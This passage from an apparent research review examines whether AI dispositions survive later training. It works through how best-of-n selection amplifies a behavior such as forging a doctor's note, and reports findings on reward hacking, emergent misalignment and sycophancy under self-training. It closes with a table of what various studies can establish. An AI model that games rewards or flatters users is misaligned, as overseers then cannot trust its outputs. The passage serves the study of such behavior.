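Many of the methods generate several answers and train on the one that scores highest, for example on the model's own confidence. Africa and Mani proved that this selection increases a bad behavior if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and reduces it if they are less likely to. Suppose a model writes a forged doctor's note in 40% of its attempts and refuses in the rest, and the method keeps the best of three. If the forged notes always score higher than the refusals, the method keeps a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens 0.6³, or 22%, of the time, so 78% of the new training examples are forged notes. If the forged notes always score lower, they make up 0.4³, or 6%, of the examples. If the score is unrelated to the behavior, the share stays at 40%.

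Much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment occurred even when Africa and Mani trained the models on their own answers without selecting among them. Selection, and having the model revise its drafts, contributed more to the increase in sycophancy. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens behaviors that stay the same across prompt wordings and repeated attempts, and weakens those that appear only some of the time. If that is right, training a model on its own answers could keep reinforcing an established disposition long after the developers stopped training for it.

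### Which outcomes can these studies distinguish?

A disposition may be kept by the same mechanism, kept by a new one, lost, or dormant. All of these studies can detect a change in ordinary behavior, but they differ in what else they can establish:

| Study | Same or new mechanism? | Lost or dormant? |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Not tested | Partly: unrelated training did not bring old behavior back |
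| Sam and colleagues | Not tested | Partly: SafeBeam can show that the model still recognizes harm, but not that it would refuse |
| Ji and colleagues | Not tested | Partly: a rapid return suggests that the older behavior was dormant |
| Bach and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* | Partly: it examines the mechanism, but not before and after training | Not tested |
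| Dubiński and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, for the prompts they tried |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, for facts |
| Africa and Mani | Not tested | Overall rates of misalignment can't show this |

The middle column is nearly empty because none of the researchers ran ablations both before and after the later training. Tice and colleagues' models would be a good place to start because they have been released, share one design, and differ mainly in what their training data contained about AI. Researchers could look for the mechanism behind the aligned choices at the end of pretraining, then check whether those choices still depend on it after post-training.
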